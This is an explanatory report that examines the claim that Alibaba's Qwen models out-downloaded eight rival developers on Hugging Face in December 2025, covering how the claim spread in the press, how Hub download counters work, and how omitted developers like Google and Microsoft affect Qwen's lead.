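# December 2025 Hugging Face download rankings of open-weight model families

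## What AIBase reported in January 2026

On 9 January 2026, the AI website AIBase published research on downloads from Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing AI models. It reported that Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, had more downloads in December 2025 than the models of eight other developers combined: Meta, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Zhipu AI, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. News accounts also gave a cumulative total of 700 million Qwen downloads by January, but no number for December itself. The result fits a wider trend that *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of open language models, documented in April, in which Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened the gap.

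### Open-weight models and the Hub

A language model such as Qwen consists mostly of parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and charge customers to send in text. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Journalists usually call these models "open source", but the strict meaning of that term requires more than downloadable weights, since a developer can release those and still keep the training data and code private.

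The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size and largely determines what hardware the model needs. In a common storage format, each parameter takes two bytes, so a model with 0.6 billion parameters (0.6B) takes about 1.2 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop. A model with 32 billion takes about 64 gigabytes, more than the graphics card in a home computer can hold. Qwen comes in both sizes and many others.

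A model family consists of all the models that one developer releases under one name. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes Qwen as a family without a single flagship, which Alibaba kept extending to new sizes, tasks and kinds of data. Some Qwen models handle only text, and others also accept images.

The American company Hugging Face runs a hosting platform called the Hub, which it reported had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models (Hugging Face, 2026). Each model has its own repository, a page with the model's files and a download counter. In the repository name Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, for instance, "2.5" is the generation, "1.5B" is the size (1.5 billion parameters), and "Instruct" means that Alibaba trained this version to follow instructions. Any download figure for "Qwen" is therefore a sum over hundreds of counters, and whoever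 calculates it has to decide which repositories to include.

Brand and Lambert (2025), in *2025 Open Models Year in Review*, gave the two traditional reasons for downloading a model instead of using a free website. The first is privacy, since a hospital that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send patient records to another company. The second is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on one's own examples, such as a firm's past correspondence with customers. They wrote that until 2025, open models lagged so far behind that few people without one of these needs would have chosen them, but that the models then improved sharply within a year. Cost can also matter, because someone who runs a downloaded model pays for hardware and electricity but pays the developer no fee per question.

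People who fine-tune or compress a model often upload the result, called a derivative model, to the Hub in a new repository. Model developers also make derivatives of each other's models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese open-weight models, reports that many Chinese laboratories at first built on Meta's freely available Llama models.

### The nine developers

Five of the nine developers in AIBase's comparison are Chinese, three are American and one is French.

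| Developer | Country | Main open-weight family | What else it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | China | Qwen | Online shopping and cloud computing |
| Meta | United States | Llama | Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek | Chatbot and paid access to its models |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-OSS | ChatGPT, which runs on closed models |
| Mistral | France | Mistral | Chatbot and services for businesses |
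| Nvidia | United States | Nemotron | Chips for training and running AI |
| Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) | China | GLM | Chatbot and services for businesses |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi | Chatbot of the same name |
| MiniMax | China | MiniMax | Apps for chat and video generation |

Alibaba began releasing open models in 2023, the first of the large Chinese technology companies to publish a language model of its own. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. According to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"*, R1 quickly became the most-liked model in the Hub's history. MiniMax had preferred to keep its models closed, but Hugging Face counted it among the companies that then turned decisively to open release.

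Fame and downloads are only loosely related here. Nathan Lambert's *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, published in his newsletter Interconnects at the start of 2026, found that Qwen dominated adoption, "with a little help from DeepSeek", and that uptake of Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot was quite limited. Those three of the eight names therefore probably added little to the total that Qwen had to beat.

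### How the claim travelled

The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper that Alibaba owns, ran the story on Monday 12 January. The financial news site Benzinga published Anusuya Lahiri's article *Alibaba Cloud's Qwen Hits 700 Million Downloads, Developers Swarm* the same day. Lahiri (2026) credited the research to "consultancy AIBase, citing Hugging Face data" and named the Hong Kong paper as a source. Lahiri also kept the qualifier "estimated" when reporting that Qwen's December downloads exceeded the combined total of the others.

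MEXC's *Qwen tops global AI rankings with 700 million users* (2026), published the same day by the cryptocurrency exchange, dropped the qualification and stated that Qwen's December downloads "were more than" those of the next eight. The same text appeared as BitcoinEthereumNews' *Qwen becomes world's most downloaded AI system with 700 million users*, credited to the crypto news site Cryptopolitan. This text and Lahiri's article quote the same sentence from AIBase, with the word "Chinese" inserted in brackets at the same place. Two writers are unlikely to have done that independently, so both probably took the quotation from the South China Morning Post. Unlike Lahiri's article, the MEXC text mentions that Alibaba owns that paper.

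The loss of the word "estimated" matters because someone has to produce such a total by choosing the repositories, reading their download counters at suitable times and adding up the results. Two careful people can get different sums. The word was the only hint in the coverage that anyone had done this work. Without it, the comparison looks like a figure that a reporter copied from Hugging Face.

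On 13 January the Chinese state news agency Xinhua published *Alibaba's Qwen leads global open-source AI community with 700 million downloads* (2026), which attributes the cumulative total to the Qwen team and the December comparison to "data from Hugging Face". It does not mention AIBase. It lists all eight developers, whereas Lahiri had named three and MEXC five. The Malaysian agency Bernama republished the dispatch the same day as *Alibaba's Qwen Leads Global Open-Source AI Community With 700 Million Downloads* (2026), and the city government of Hangzhou, where Alibaba has its headquarters, put it on its website.

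The two versions credit different sources, one a consultancy and the other the platform's own records, but they appear to be the same claim because they share an error. Lahiri wrote of the "following eight most popular models" and Xinhua of the "next eight most popular models", but Xinhua then listed eight companies, which shows that the comparison was between developers. Taken literally, the phrase compares a family of several hundred models with eight individual models, whose combined downloads would be much easier to exceed. Two people who had each worked through the download counts would probably not have described the result in the same wrong way.

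Further retellings changed other parts of it:

- MENA Startup Digest's *Alibaba Cloud's Qwen AI Dominates Open Source With Over 700 Million Downloads* still credited AIBase with the December comparison, but presented the cumulative total as an announcement by Alibaba Cloud, the company's computing division.
- Open Source For You's *Alibaba's Qwen Overtakes Western Rivals In Global AI Adoption* turned the downloads into "installs".
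- On an investors' forum, a contributor to the thread *Alibaba and other Chinese tech* relayed a post from the social network X in which the eight competitors had become seven, and Qwen had become the AI that developers use most in the whole world.

The worst of these errors is the change from downloads to users in the two crypto headlines. A single user can download a model many times, and an automated system can do so many times a day. The Hub has 13 million users, so 700 million downloads average more than fifty per user. The headlines may also have confused the models with Alibaba's consumer chatbot, also called Qwen, which TechBriefly (2025) credited with 30 million monthly active users in early December 2025. People install that app on their phones without using the Hub, so its users and downloads don't belong in AIBase's comparison.

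### Where the 700 million comes from

Most accounts reported the two figures together, although they come from different sources. Lahiri linked only the December comparison to AIBase and gave no source for the 700 million figure. Xinhua traced that figure to the Qwen team, so it is a company's statement about its own product.

About four weeks earlier, in mid-December, TechBriefly had reported more than 600 million downloads for Qwen 3, which is only one generation of the family. The January accounts give 700 million for Qwen as a whole. If both were right, all the earlier generations together would account for very little, which is hard to believe because they had been on the Hub for up to two years longer. TechBriefly probably attributed the whole family's downloads to Qwen 3.

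A count from outside the company is harder to reconcile with the Qwen team's total of 700 million downloads for the entire family since 2023. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) used a large dataset of Hugging Face download histories and found that the smaller Qwen2.5 models, those with up to 7 billion parameters, had more than 750 million downloads in 2025 alone. The two totals cannot follow the same rules about which repositories and downloads to include. The 700 million figure depends on a counting method that the news accounts do not specify, so readers cannot look it up and confirm it.

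The same holds for the number of derivatives. In January the Qwen team reported more than 180,000. By the middle of 2025, Hugging Face had counted over 113,000 models with Qwen as their base and over 200,000 repositories tagged Qwen. The team's figure therefore lies between a count based on a narrow definition and one based on a broad definition.

Later figures give reason to treat Alibaba's own totals with some care. In August 2026 the company told journalists by email that its models had accumulated more than 3 billion downloads in six months, as Fortune (2026) reported. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* compared this with a Hugging Face report from the day before, which counted 2,045 million for Qwen in the year so far. Alibaba's figure was almost 50% higher. It also claimed more than 300,000 derivatives, while Hugging Face counted 151,448, fewer than even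 the team had claimed in January. Alibaba may have included downloads from ModelScope, its own hosting platform, which would explain part of the first gap. Qwen led in August by either count. These gaps don't prove that the 700 million was too high, and the count by Praas and colleagues would suggest that it was too low.

### What AIBase is

The software directory Firsto lists AIBase as an AI news and development platform with daily news, tutorials and product listings. The entry on Peerlist, a networking site where people present their projects, is more promotional and advertises news, tutorials, new products and "lucrative AI opportunities". Neither entry mentions consulting or original research, although the word "consultancy" suggests a firm with analysts who gather data for clients.

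AIbase's *Trae International Version Launches Paid Subscription Model* (2025), which covers the price of a ByteDance programming tool, is presented as a report "compiled by AIbase" from the latest online information. This is ordinary news aggregation. One article from May 2025 cannot establish how the site produced its research on Qwen, but it makes it more likely that AIBase passed on someone else's count than that it made its own. If so, the most likely source is the analysis that Lambert had published at Interconnects in the same week.

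Press accounts are the only record of AIBase's method, and they contain almost nothing about it. They give the data source (Hugging Face), the month, the outcome and, in one case, the word "estimated". They do not give the total for either side, list the repositories counted or explain how anyone calculated a figure for December. The one sentence they quote at length, in which AIBase mentions "tens of thousands of real-world applications" built on Qwen and a "historic peak" for Chinese open models, does not clarify the method. Download counts cannot show how many applications exist, and AIBase's basis for that number is also unclear.

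## What Hugging Face counts as a download

AIBase's data came from the Hub's download counters. The Hub counts requests for certain small files as downloads, so a program that only checks whether its copy of a model is up to date can raise the total.

### The counting rule

A large model's repository can hold dozens of files, because developers split the parameters into pieces of a few gigabytes each and sometimes offer the same model in several formats. If the Hub counted every file, one person fetching one model would register as dozens of downloads. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains how the company avoids this. In each repository the Hub counts requests only for a few "query files". The usual one is config.json, a short text file that describes the model's structure, which a program normally reads before it loads the parameters. The count then works like this:

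1. Someone starts a program that uses Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.
2. The program asks the Hub for config.json.
3. The Hub answers and adds one to that repository's counter.
4. The program asks for the parameters, about 3 gigabytes, and the Hub sends them without adding anything.

The program's request in the second step can be a GET request, which asks for the file itself, or a HEAD request, which asks only for information about the file, such as its size and version. Hugging Face counts both. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*, the standard download function contacts the Hub to check for a newer version even when the latest one is already on the user's disk, unless the user has switched on an offline mode. A user of LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building programs around language models, asked about such requests in *Why does LlamaIndex make requests to*. The log showed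 a HEAD request for config.json, and the user reported such requests every time the program started. Someone who fetched a model in November and started such a program once a day in December could therefore add 31 downloads without fetching the model again.

Hugging Face's own services have also raised download counts. In an older forum thread, *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, jodiak asked why a private model showed about 11 downloads when its owner had only viewed its page. Hugging Face's julien-c replied that a demonstration tool on the page loaded the model in the background, which increased the count.

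For datasets, Hugging Face counts all the files that one internet address fetches within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*. The documented rule for models has no such window, so ten requests for config.json within a minute count as ten downloads.

The Hub counts downloads differently for some kinds of repository. The GGUF format, popular with people who run models on home computers, packs a whole model into one file. GGUF repositories often offer the same model at several levels of compression, with one file for each. The Hub counts every GGUF file, so downloading an entire repository with eight of them counts as eight downloads. Hugging Face accepts this because most people download only one. Software libraries can also register their own query files. For NeMo, Nvidia's toolkit for building models, the Hub counts all files ending in ".nemo".

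These exceptions can also make a download count too low. The developer of two models reported in *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing* that both counts had stayed at zero for months, although both repositories contained a config.json file. Hugging Face's support staff helped find the cause, and the counts appeared after the developer removed the "colpali" tag from the models. The tag had probably made the Hub look for a different query file.

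Lambert and Brand define a download more loosely, as "any HTTP request to the model file hosting endpoint", but their figures follow the query-file rule because they read the Hub's counters, and they refer readers to Hugging Face's documentation. Taken literally, their definition would give a model split into thirty files at least thirty downloads each time someone fetched it. The query-file rule was probably in force in December 2025, because a contributor to the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026) described it in the same terms the following June.

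### From running totals to a figure for December

The Hub publicly shows two download totals for each model, one for the last 30 days and one for the time since the repository was created. The 30-day total can fall from one day to the next as busy days drop out of the window. Neither total measures downloads in a calendar month. When AIBase published its research on 9 January, the 30-day total went back only to about 10 December.

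Developers can get exact figures for their own models. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes a service that lets paying organisations export each model's daily downloads. With a subscription, Alibaba could look up Qwen's December downloads, but not Meta's or DeepSeek's. To compare developers, an outsider has to save each model's all-time count at the start and end of the month and subtract the first from the second. If AIBase's comparison was made this way, whoever made it must have been collecting data since the beginning of December.

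Since early July 2025, Lambert and Brand's program has recorded the all-time download count of every public model once a day. For earlier months they used historical data from Hugging Face, which contained large swings they could not explain. To remove these, they filtered out daily counts that fell outside the middle half of a model's daily counts by more than 2.5 times the width of that half (the interquartile range). They did not filter the data from August 2025 onwards, so any burst of automated requests in December 2025 remains in their figure for that month.

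In their cumulative series, a month's label refers to the first day of the month, so the total for "December 2025" ends on 30 November. Their monthly figures, however, seem to cover the month named. They suggest that the release of Qwen3.5 in February 2026 may have inflated Qwen's figure for that month, which makes sense only if the figure covers February.

Subtraction also assumes that an all-time count never falls, and in June 2026 several did. The person who opened the forum thread about the decreases had been saving the counts once a day, and posted these examples:

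| Model | 8 June 2026 | 13 June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 19,704,972 | 18,001,904 | −8.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 11,183,510 | 10,782,371 | −3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6,692,783 | 5,999,035 | −10.4% |

Hugging Face replied that this was a "known issue" the team was working on, but gave no cause. The true reductions must have been larger than the table shows, since people presumably kept downloading the models during those five days. The reductions also differed between models, so a revision can change the ratio between two developers' totals as well as the totals themselves.

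Monthly figures calculated by subtraction record revisions in the wrong month. If in June Hugging Face removes a million faulty downloads that were counted in December, the June figure will be a million too low and the published December figure won't change. No evidence shows that this happened to the December 2025 counts, but nobody outside Hugging Face can rule it out.

In March 2026, Hugging Face researcher yjernite argued in *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?* that looking for a model's "true download count" is tempting but misguided, and listed choices that change the number, including how to treat HEAD requests and whether to remove spam after the fact. Hugging Face's *HF Data for Research* recommends the counts for following trends and making relative comparisons, but calls them less reliable for absolute comparisons and "fine-grained rankings". AIBase's claim is a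 relative comparison between large totals, which is among the better uses of the data, whereas Alibaba's figure of 700 million is an absolute count.

### Automated requests

Much of the traffic on the Hub is automated. Programmers on large projects set up tests that run each time someone proposes a change, a practice called continuous integration. In projects that work with language models, many of these tests have to load one, and programmers usually choose a small model because it loads quickly and runs on cheap hardware.

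vLLM is a widely used program for running open models on servers. According to *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026), its full test suite has 266 jobs, and its maintainers start hundreds of test runs a day, many of which include only the jobs relevant to a particular change. Most of the jobs use smaller models.

To save time, the maintainers download each model once to storage shared by all the machines in a group. This saves many gigabytes of traffic, but it may not lower the download count much. A program that reads the shared copy can still send the Hub a request to check whether config.json has changed, and the Hub counts that request as a download. Luu does not mention whether the tests run in offline mode, which would prevent these requests.

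A worked example for December shows how much the download count can differ from actual use. It compares the Hub's rule with a stricter one that counts at most one download of a model per user per day, on the assumption that each request touches one query file once.

| What happens in December | Hub's counter | At most one per user per day |
|---|---|---|
| An automated test requests a model 200 times a day | 6,200 | 31 |
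| A company copies a model once to its own storage and answers millions of questions with it | 1 | 1 |
| A company restarts one server every day, and the server checks the Hub each time | 31 | 31 |

The Hub's counter records 6,200 times as many downloads for the test as for the model that answers millions of questions. The stricter rule reduces the ratio to 31 by removing repeated requests, but it cannot account for use that the Hub does not record. Lambert and Brand acknowledge that automated tests and bots inflate the totals, "particularly for small models", and that a large deployment can count as a single download.

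The public counters occasionally show implausible numbers. In *Report*, llama-anon asked whether a counter was broken because it showed 758 million downloads of one model in one month, more than the Qwen team claimed in January 2026 for its whole family since 2023. The cause is unknown, but a single counter that is faulty or driven largely by automated downloads could add that much to a developer's total.

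### Counting each user once a day

The most careful attempt to remove automated traffic uses data that the public cannot see. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025. Several of them work for the company. They applied three filters:

- They counted at most one download of a model per user per day. This is deduplication, and it turns the 6,200 downloads in the example into 31.
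- They left out every model with fewer than 200 downloads in total, since hardly anyone except its developer is likely to use such a model. This removed more than half of the 1.88 million models on the Hub, but the remaining 851,000 still accounted for 97.6% of downloads.
- For their main rankings, they counted a download only if it took place within a year of the model's creation.

The age limit excludes automatic downloads that remain after deduplication. Even with repeats removed, Longpre and colleagues found a disproportionate number of downloads for models from before 2023, which they attributed to old software that keeps loading the same model automatically. Their example is OPT-125M, a very small language model from Meta that vLLM's tests downloaded automatically, although hardly anyone was using it for anything else. If a thousand programmers each run a test like this every day, deduplication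 still leaves a thousand downloads a day. The age limit removes all of them once the model is a year old.

The age limit also removes real use of older models. Longpre and colleagues accepted this because a better or more efficient version usually appears within a year. A later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that, with no age limit, old models for sorting and searching text and images made up a large part of downloads in recent years. A six-month limit made the main trends sharper but did not otherwise change them.

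The limit would exclude all December 2025 downloads of the Qwen2.5 models, which Alibaba released more than a year earlier, in September 2024. Some of those downloads surely came from forgotten scripts and others from people who still liked the models, but the filter can't separate the two.

Deduplication can fail because it depends on recognising returning users. Longpre and colleagues do not explain how the internal records identify users. The request logs that Hugging Face sells to publishers identify users by account, or by IP address if they are not logged in. Luu describes rented test machines that start up, run a single job and shut down. If each machine had a new address and did not log in, one project could be counted as hundreds of users, and the 31 downloads in the example could rise back towards 6,200.

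Lambert and Brand's monthly figures almost certainly include repeated requests, because they come from Hugging Face's public counters. Longpre and colleagues describe the public data as less precise than the deduplicated data they used, and Hugging Face warns publishers that the figures in its analytics service are "not deduplicated by user". The later version of the paper presents deduplication as the way Hugging Face reports downloads, which could lead readers to assume that the public counts exclude repeats.

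Deduplication may make a very large difference to download counts. Longpre and colleagues counted 2.2 billion downloads for 851,000 models over five years, while Lambert and Brand counted more than 3 billion for roughly 1,500 models in about half that time, from November 2023 to March 2026. Deduplication cannot explain the whole gap, because the periods differ and downloads grew quickly after August 2025.

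### Why DeepSeek came out ahead of Qwen

Longpre and colleagues also ranked developers by their share of downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, counting only models created in that period. These were the top five accounts:

| Account on the Hub | Share of downloads | What it mainly publishes |
|---|---|---|
| lmstudio-community | 16.4% | Converted copies of other developers' models |
| deepseek-ai | 9.6% | DeepSeek's own models |
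| comfy | 5.4% | Repackaged models for making images and video |
| Qwen | 4.6% | Alibaba's Qwen models |
| stable-diffusion | 3.6% | Models for making images |

DeepSeek had twice Qwen's share in Longpre and colleagues' data, whereas AIBase's comparison for December put Qwen far ahead. The difference in period doesn't seem to fully explain this, even though Longpre and colleagues' data includes the excitement over DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and ends four months before December. The public counters already showed Qwen well ahead that summer. In Lambert and Brand's data, Qwen had accumulated 325.4 million downloads by the end of August 2025, while DeepSeek still had only 128.2 million in January 2026. Most of Qwen's downloads were recent, since all Chinese models together had reached just 97 million by March 2025.

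The choice of models doesn't explain much either. Longpre and colleagues included every kind of model on the Hub, while Lambert and Brand tracked only those that produce text. Adding image and speech models reduces both companies' shares but doesn't change their order, except possibly through a few models that one list includes and the other may not. One of these is Janus-Pro-7B, a DeepSeek model that can make images, which had 0.8% of all downloads. Without it, DeepSeek would still have 8.8%. The age limit excluded Qwen models from before August 2024, which probably reduced Alibaba's share somewhat, but Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 both came out later.

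This leaves deduplication as the most likely explanation. DeepSeek's share depended heavily on a few famous models. R1 alone had 2.8% of all downloads, and R1, DeepSeek-V3 and Janus-Pro-7B together matched the entire Qwen account. R1 has 671 billion parameters, far too many for a routine software test, so its requests probably came from many users who each made a few. Deduplication removes few such requests. Qwen offers many small models that suit automated testing, where deduplication can reduce thousands of requests to a few dozen.

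Qwen's 4.6% share supports this. Even 4.6% of all 2.2 billion downloads since 2020 would be only about 100 million. Praas and colleagues counted more than seven times as many downloads for the smaller Qwen2.5 models in 2025. The two periods overlap by only about eight months, and the counts may not include the same repositories, but repeated requests could easily account for much of the difference.

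The table also understates how many people used a Qwen model in some form, because it counts each download under the account that uploaded the files. One compressed copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, labeled in its name as another group's conversion, had 0.9% of all downloads, a fifth as many as Alibaba's whole account. The far larger share of lmstudio-community must include copies of both Qwen and DeepSeek models, but the table does not divide it between them. If Qwen's part exceeded DeepSeek's by more than five percentage points, Alibaba would rank above DeepSeek. These copies cannot explain the disagreement with Lambert and Brand, because their list of mainline models also appears to leave out most of them.

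Neither AIBase nor Lambert and Brand published a deduplicated figure for December 2025. Qwen's lead that month is therefore measured in requests, and its lead in users could be quite different.

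## Which eight developers were compared, and by how much Qwen led

AIBase gave no totals for December 2025, but Lambert and Brand published some in April 2026. They counted 87.5 million downloads in December for Qwen and 61.3 million for Meta, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Zhipu AI, Moonshot AI and MiniMax combined. Qwen led these eight developers by 26.2 million downloads, or 43%, and had 59% of the total for all nine.

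Small counting errors cannot reverse a lead of that size, but automated requests could, because they inflate downloads more for a family with as many small models as Qwen. Removing 30% of Qwen's downloads and none of its rivals' would make Qwen's total equal to their combined total.

### Who contributed to the 61.3 million

Lambert and Brand do not divide the December total between the eight developers. They do give figures for longer periods around that month, from which rough monthly averages follow:

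| Developer | Downloads over a longer period | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 152.3 million, September 2025 to February 2026 | about 25 million |
| DeepSeek | 118.0 million, July 2025 to March 2026 | 13 to 15 million |
| OpenAI | 79.0 million, August 2025 to March 2026 | 10 to 11 million |
| Mistral | at most 98 million, March 2025 to February 2026 | at most 8 million |
| Nvidia | 30.7 million, August 2025 to March 2026 | about 4 million |

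Meta's figure is the rise in Llama's cumulative downloads, from 323.7 million to 476.0 million. Mistral's figure is an upper limit because it covers all the European models that Lambert and Brand track, including Hugging Face's small SmolLM models.

The five averages add up to about 62 million downloads, slightly more than all eight developers had in December. Some of the five must have been below their average that month, and Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax probably accounted for few of the downloads. This agrees with Lambert, who likened the adoption of models from Zhipu, Nvidia, Moonshot and MiniMax to "a rounding error" in a post at Interconnects.

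Individual models from these developers added few downloads compared with Qwen's total. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in early November, gained about 350,000 downloads between its 30th and 60th day on the Hub, according to Lambert and Brand. That period nearly coincides with December, when Qwen's models together received that many downloads roughly every three hours. Zhipu's GLM-4.7 and MiniMax's M2.1, both released in late December, had 144,000 and 246,000 downloads after 30 days. DeepSeek's new V3.2 had only 114,000 after 30 days, so nearly all of DeepSeek's December downloads must have been of older models.

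OpenAI did much better with a new release, GPT-OSS, which consists of two models. The larger one, with 120 billion parameters, gained 11.2 million downloads between its 90th and 180th day, or nearly 4 million a month. Lambert noted at Interconnects that the two models together had about as many monthly downloads at the end of 2025 as all of DeepSeek's models or all of Mistral's.

Meta had by far the most downloads of the eight developers in December, perhaps two fifths of their total, although it was no longer updating or supporting the Llama models.

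### Which models Lambert and Brand counted

Lambert and Brand's daily snapshots cover every public model on the Hub, but their totals include only models they chose by hand. The list is meant to cover every prominent open language model released since ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Each model must accept and produce text, and may also accept images. Interconnects reported 1,152 models on the list at the start of January 2026, and Lambert and Brand reported about 1,500 in April. By August it had grown to a "core few thousand", according to Interconnects' *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard*.

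The figures of 87.5 million and 61.3 million come from the April publication, so they may be based on a longer list of models than the chart in Lambert's January post. Models that Lambert and Brand added later can change the December totals only if those models were already out that month. The list is public, and anyone who saved the download counts in December could repeat the calculation.

Lambert and Brand exclude several popular kinds of model, including embedding models, which turn a text into a series of numbers so that a search engine can compare it with other texts, and models that make images from a description. They argue that small specialised models, such as those that only sort texts into categories, can dominate download counts while having little effect on technical progress.

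These exclusions greatly reduce Google's count. When Longpre and colleagues counted downloads of all kinds of models since 2020, Google was the top developer, with 6.5%. One of the most downloaded models was Google's BERT, a 2018 model that programmers use mainly for search and for sorting texts. Lambert and Brand exclude BERT on both counts, because it is older than ChatGPT and does not write text. The exclusions also remove some of Qwen's downloads, because the Qwen3 generation includes embedding models, but Alibaba has no equivalent of BERT.

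Lambert and Brand also classify a model by the organisation that released it, even when it was made from another developer's model. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further on text generated by R1. It had 24.7 million downloads by late May 2026, almost as many as R1. Its December downloads are presumably included in the 61.3 million for Qwen's rivals, although Alibaba built the original model.

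Lambert and Brand collected these data for the ATOM Project, Lambert's campaign for stronger American open models. Lambert also worked at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit whose Olmo models are on the list. A large Chinese lead supports the campaign's argument that American developers need to catch up, so readers may reasonably question the selection. Lambert and Brand excluded embedding models under a stated rule and took the raw counts from Hugging Face, but they give no reason for choosing these eight rivals, which makes that choice harder to justify.

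### The likely source of AIBase's claim

Lambert published *8 plots that explain the state of open models* in the week of 5 January 2026, and AIBase's research appeared that Friday. Lambert's post treats December as a complete month and contains the same comparison. It reports that Qwen's December downloads "well outnumber literally every other organization we're tracking combined". Those organisations include DeepSeek, Meta and the six others in the preceding chart, the same eight that Xinhua listed a week later.

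The matching names are the best evidence that AIBase relied on this post. Someone making an independent list of Qwen's largest competitors would almost certainly have included Google and would have had little reason to include MiniMax. Lambert built the list from the preceding chart, which compared a few small Qwen models with six organisations, most of them new to open models, and then added the two largest rivals.

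The post could also be the source of the mistaken phrase "next eight most popular models". Interconnects described Meta and DeepSeek as the "second and third most downloaded creators", after Qwen. A reader who then saw six more names could easily conclude that the eight were the next in rank. Lambert and Brand later used similar wording, referring to "the next eight major organizations" in the caption of their chart for February 2026, when Qwen's lead was even larger.

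The word "estimated" in Lahiri's article is also consistent with this origin, since Lambert had calculated the monthly figures from snapshots of a selected list. AIBase's reference to "tens of thousands of real-world applications" must have come from elsewhere, because the post contains nothing about them.

The cumulative total of 700 million also fits Lambert and Brand's data, although the Chinese news agency credited it to the Qwen team. This is an inference from four numbers:

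1. Qwen had 942.1 million downloads by 1 March 2026.
2. It had 153.6 million in February, which leaves 788.5 million on 1 February.
3. If the total on 1 January was 700 million, January must have added about 88 million.
4. December had added 87.5 million, so 88 million is a plausible figure for January.

Going back one more month gives about 612 million on 1 December. That would account for the mid-December figure of "more than 600 million", which TechBriefly reported alongside statements from Brand and Lambert's year-end review. The review refers readers to the ATOM Project for download data. The two round numbers, a month apart, therefore both match the same series.

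Other counting methods can give different totals, and the count by Praas and colleagues is much higher. The Qwen team's total may match Lambert's because the team took it from Lambert's charts or applied similar rules to its own data.

The calculation depends on the date of Qwen's 942.1 million total. Under Lambert and Brand's rule for labelling months, that date is 1 March, but one of their captions gives the same number alongside totals for 27 March. If Qwen's total also dates from 27 March, and its downloads continued at February's rate, it would have had only about 640 million on 1 February, which does not fit the 700 million figure. This does not affect the evidence that AIBase used Lambert's post, which rests on the eight names.

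### Google, Microsoft and the "next eight"

The eight developers were not the next eight after Qwen. Lambert and Brand name 24 developers whose models they track, and the comparison leaves out 15 of them, including Google, Microsoft, IBM, Tencent and Baidu. Google and Microsoft are the surprising omissions, because they were among only six leading developers of open models for which Lambert and Brand requested historical data from Hugging Face.

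About a tenth of the new derivatives on the Hub were based on Google's Gemma models, roughly the same share as for Llama. Gemma-3-1b-it had 36.5 million downloads by late May 2026, the third-highest count among tracked models with fewer than a billion parameters. Its lifetime downloads exceeded the combined downloads of all Nvidia's tracked models between August 2025 and late March.

Neither Google nor Microsoft has published a December figure that follows Lambert and Brand's rules, so their downloads have to be estimated. One estimate starts with the 723 million downloads of all American models by March 2026. Subtracting Llama (476.0 million), GPT-OSS (79.0 million) and the models of Nvidia, Ai2 and IBM (54.1 million) leaves about 114 million. This remainder covers the whole period since November 2023 and includes two smaller developers, Snowflake and AI21 Labs, as well as Google and Microsoft.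 It could be about 20 million higher, because some of the subtracted figures seem to run to late March.

About a fifth of these downloads would have had to occur in December alone to close the gap of 26.2 million. That is unlikely, because even if all of them had occurred in the six months from September to February, they would have averaged at most about 22 million a month.

The regional totals add up to only 2.04 billion downloads worldwide, while Lambert and Brand report more than 3 billion for all the models on their list. Most of the difference probably dates from before August 2025, a period for which they filtered out unusual peaks and had data for only the six companies. The filter may have removed many Gemma downloads from those months, but it did not affect December.

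Google's own count is higher. Google's *FunctionGemma*, which announced a small model for carrying out commands on phones and other devices, says downloads of the Gemma family grew by 200 million in 2025, from 100 million to over 300 million, or about 17 million a month. That one-year growth exceeds the remainder of 114 million, which covers more than two years, so Google must have counted something that Lambert and Brand did not, possibly downloads from other platforms or of specialised models not on their list. Google did not explain its later total of one billion either. TNW's *Google says Gemma has passed a billion downloads* pointed out that Google gave no breakdown by model, year or platform.

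eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* reports Hugging Face figures for the first seven months of 2026, when Google had a fifth as many downloads as Qwen. Applying that ratio to Qwen's December total gives a similar estimate for Google, about 18 million.

If Google had 17 or 18 million, Microsoft would have needed another 8 or 9 million for the rivals' combined downloads to match Qwen's. Microsoft's main family of open language models, Phi, does not appear in Lambert and Brand's lists of the ten most downloaded models in each size class. The lists do include two of Microsoft's Florence-2 models, which describe images in words. These had 32.6 million downloads by late May 2026, nearly two years after their release, or about 1.4 million a month. Phi could still have had a substantial total without making the lists, because several of its models are in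 the class from 1 to 5 billion parameters, where a model needed 39.4 million downloads to place tenth.

The table shows how Qwen's lead would change under different assumptions about the missing developers.

| Assumption | Rivals' downloads in December | Qwen's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Only the eight named developers | 61.3 million | 43% |
| Google and Microsoft had 9.5 million (the remainder of 114 million, spread evenly over one year) | 70.8 million | 24% |
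| Google had 17 million (its own count), Microsoft none | 78.3 million | 12% |
| Google and Microsoft had 22 million (the higher remainder, all within six months) | 83.3 million | 5% |

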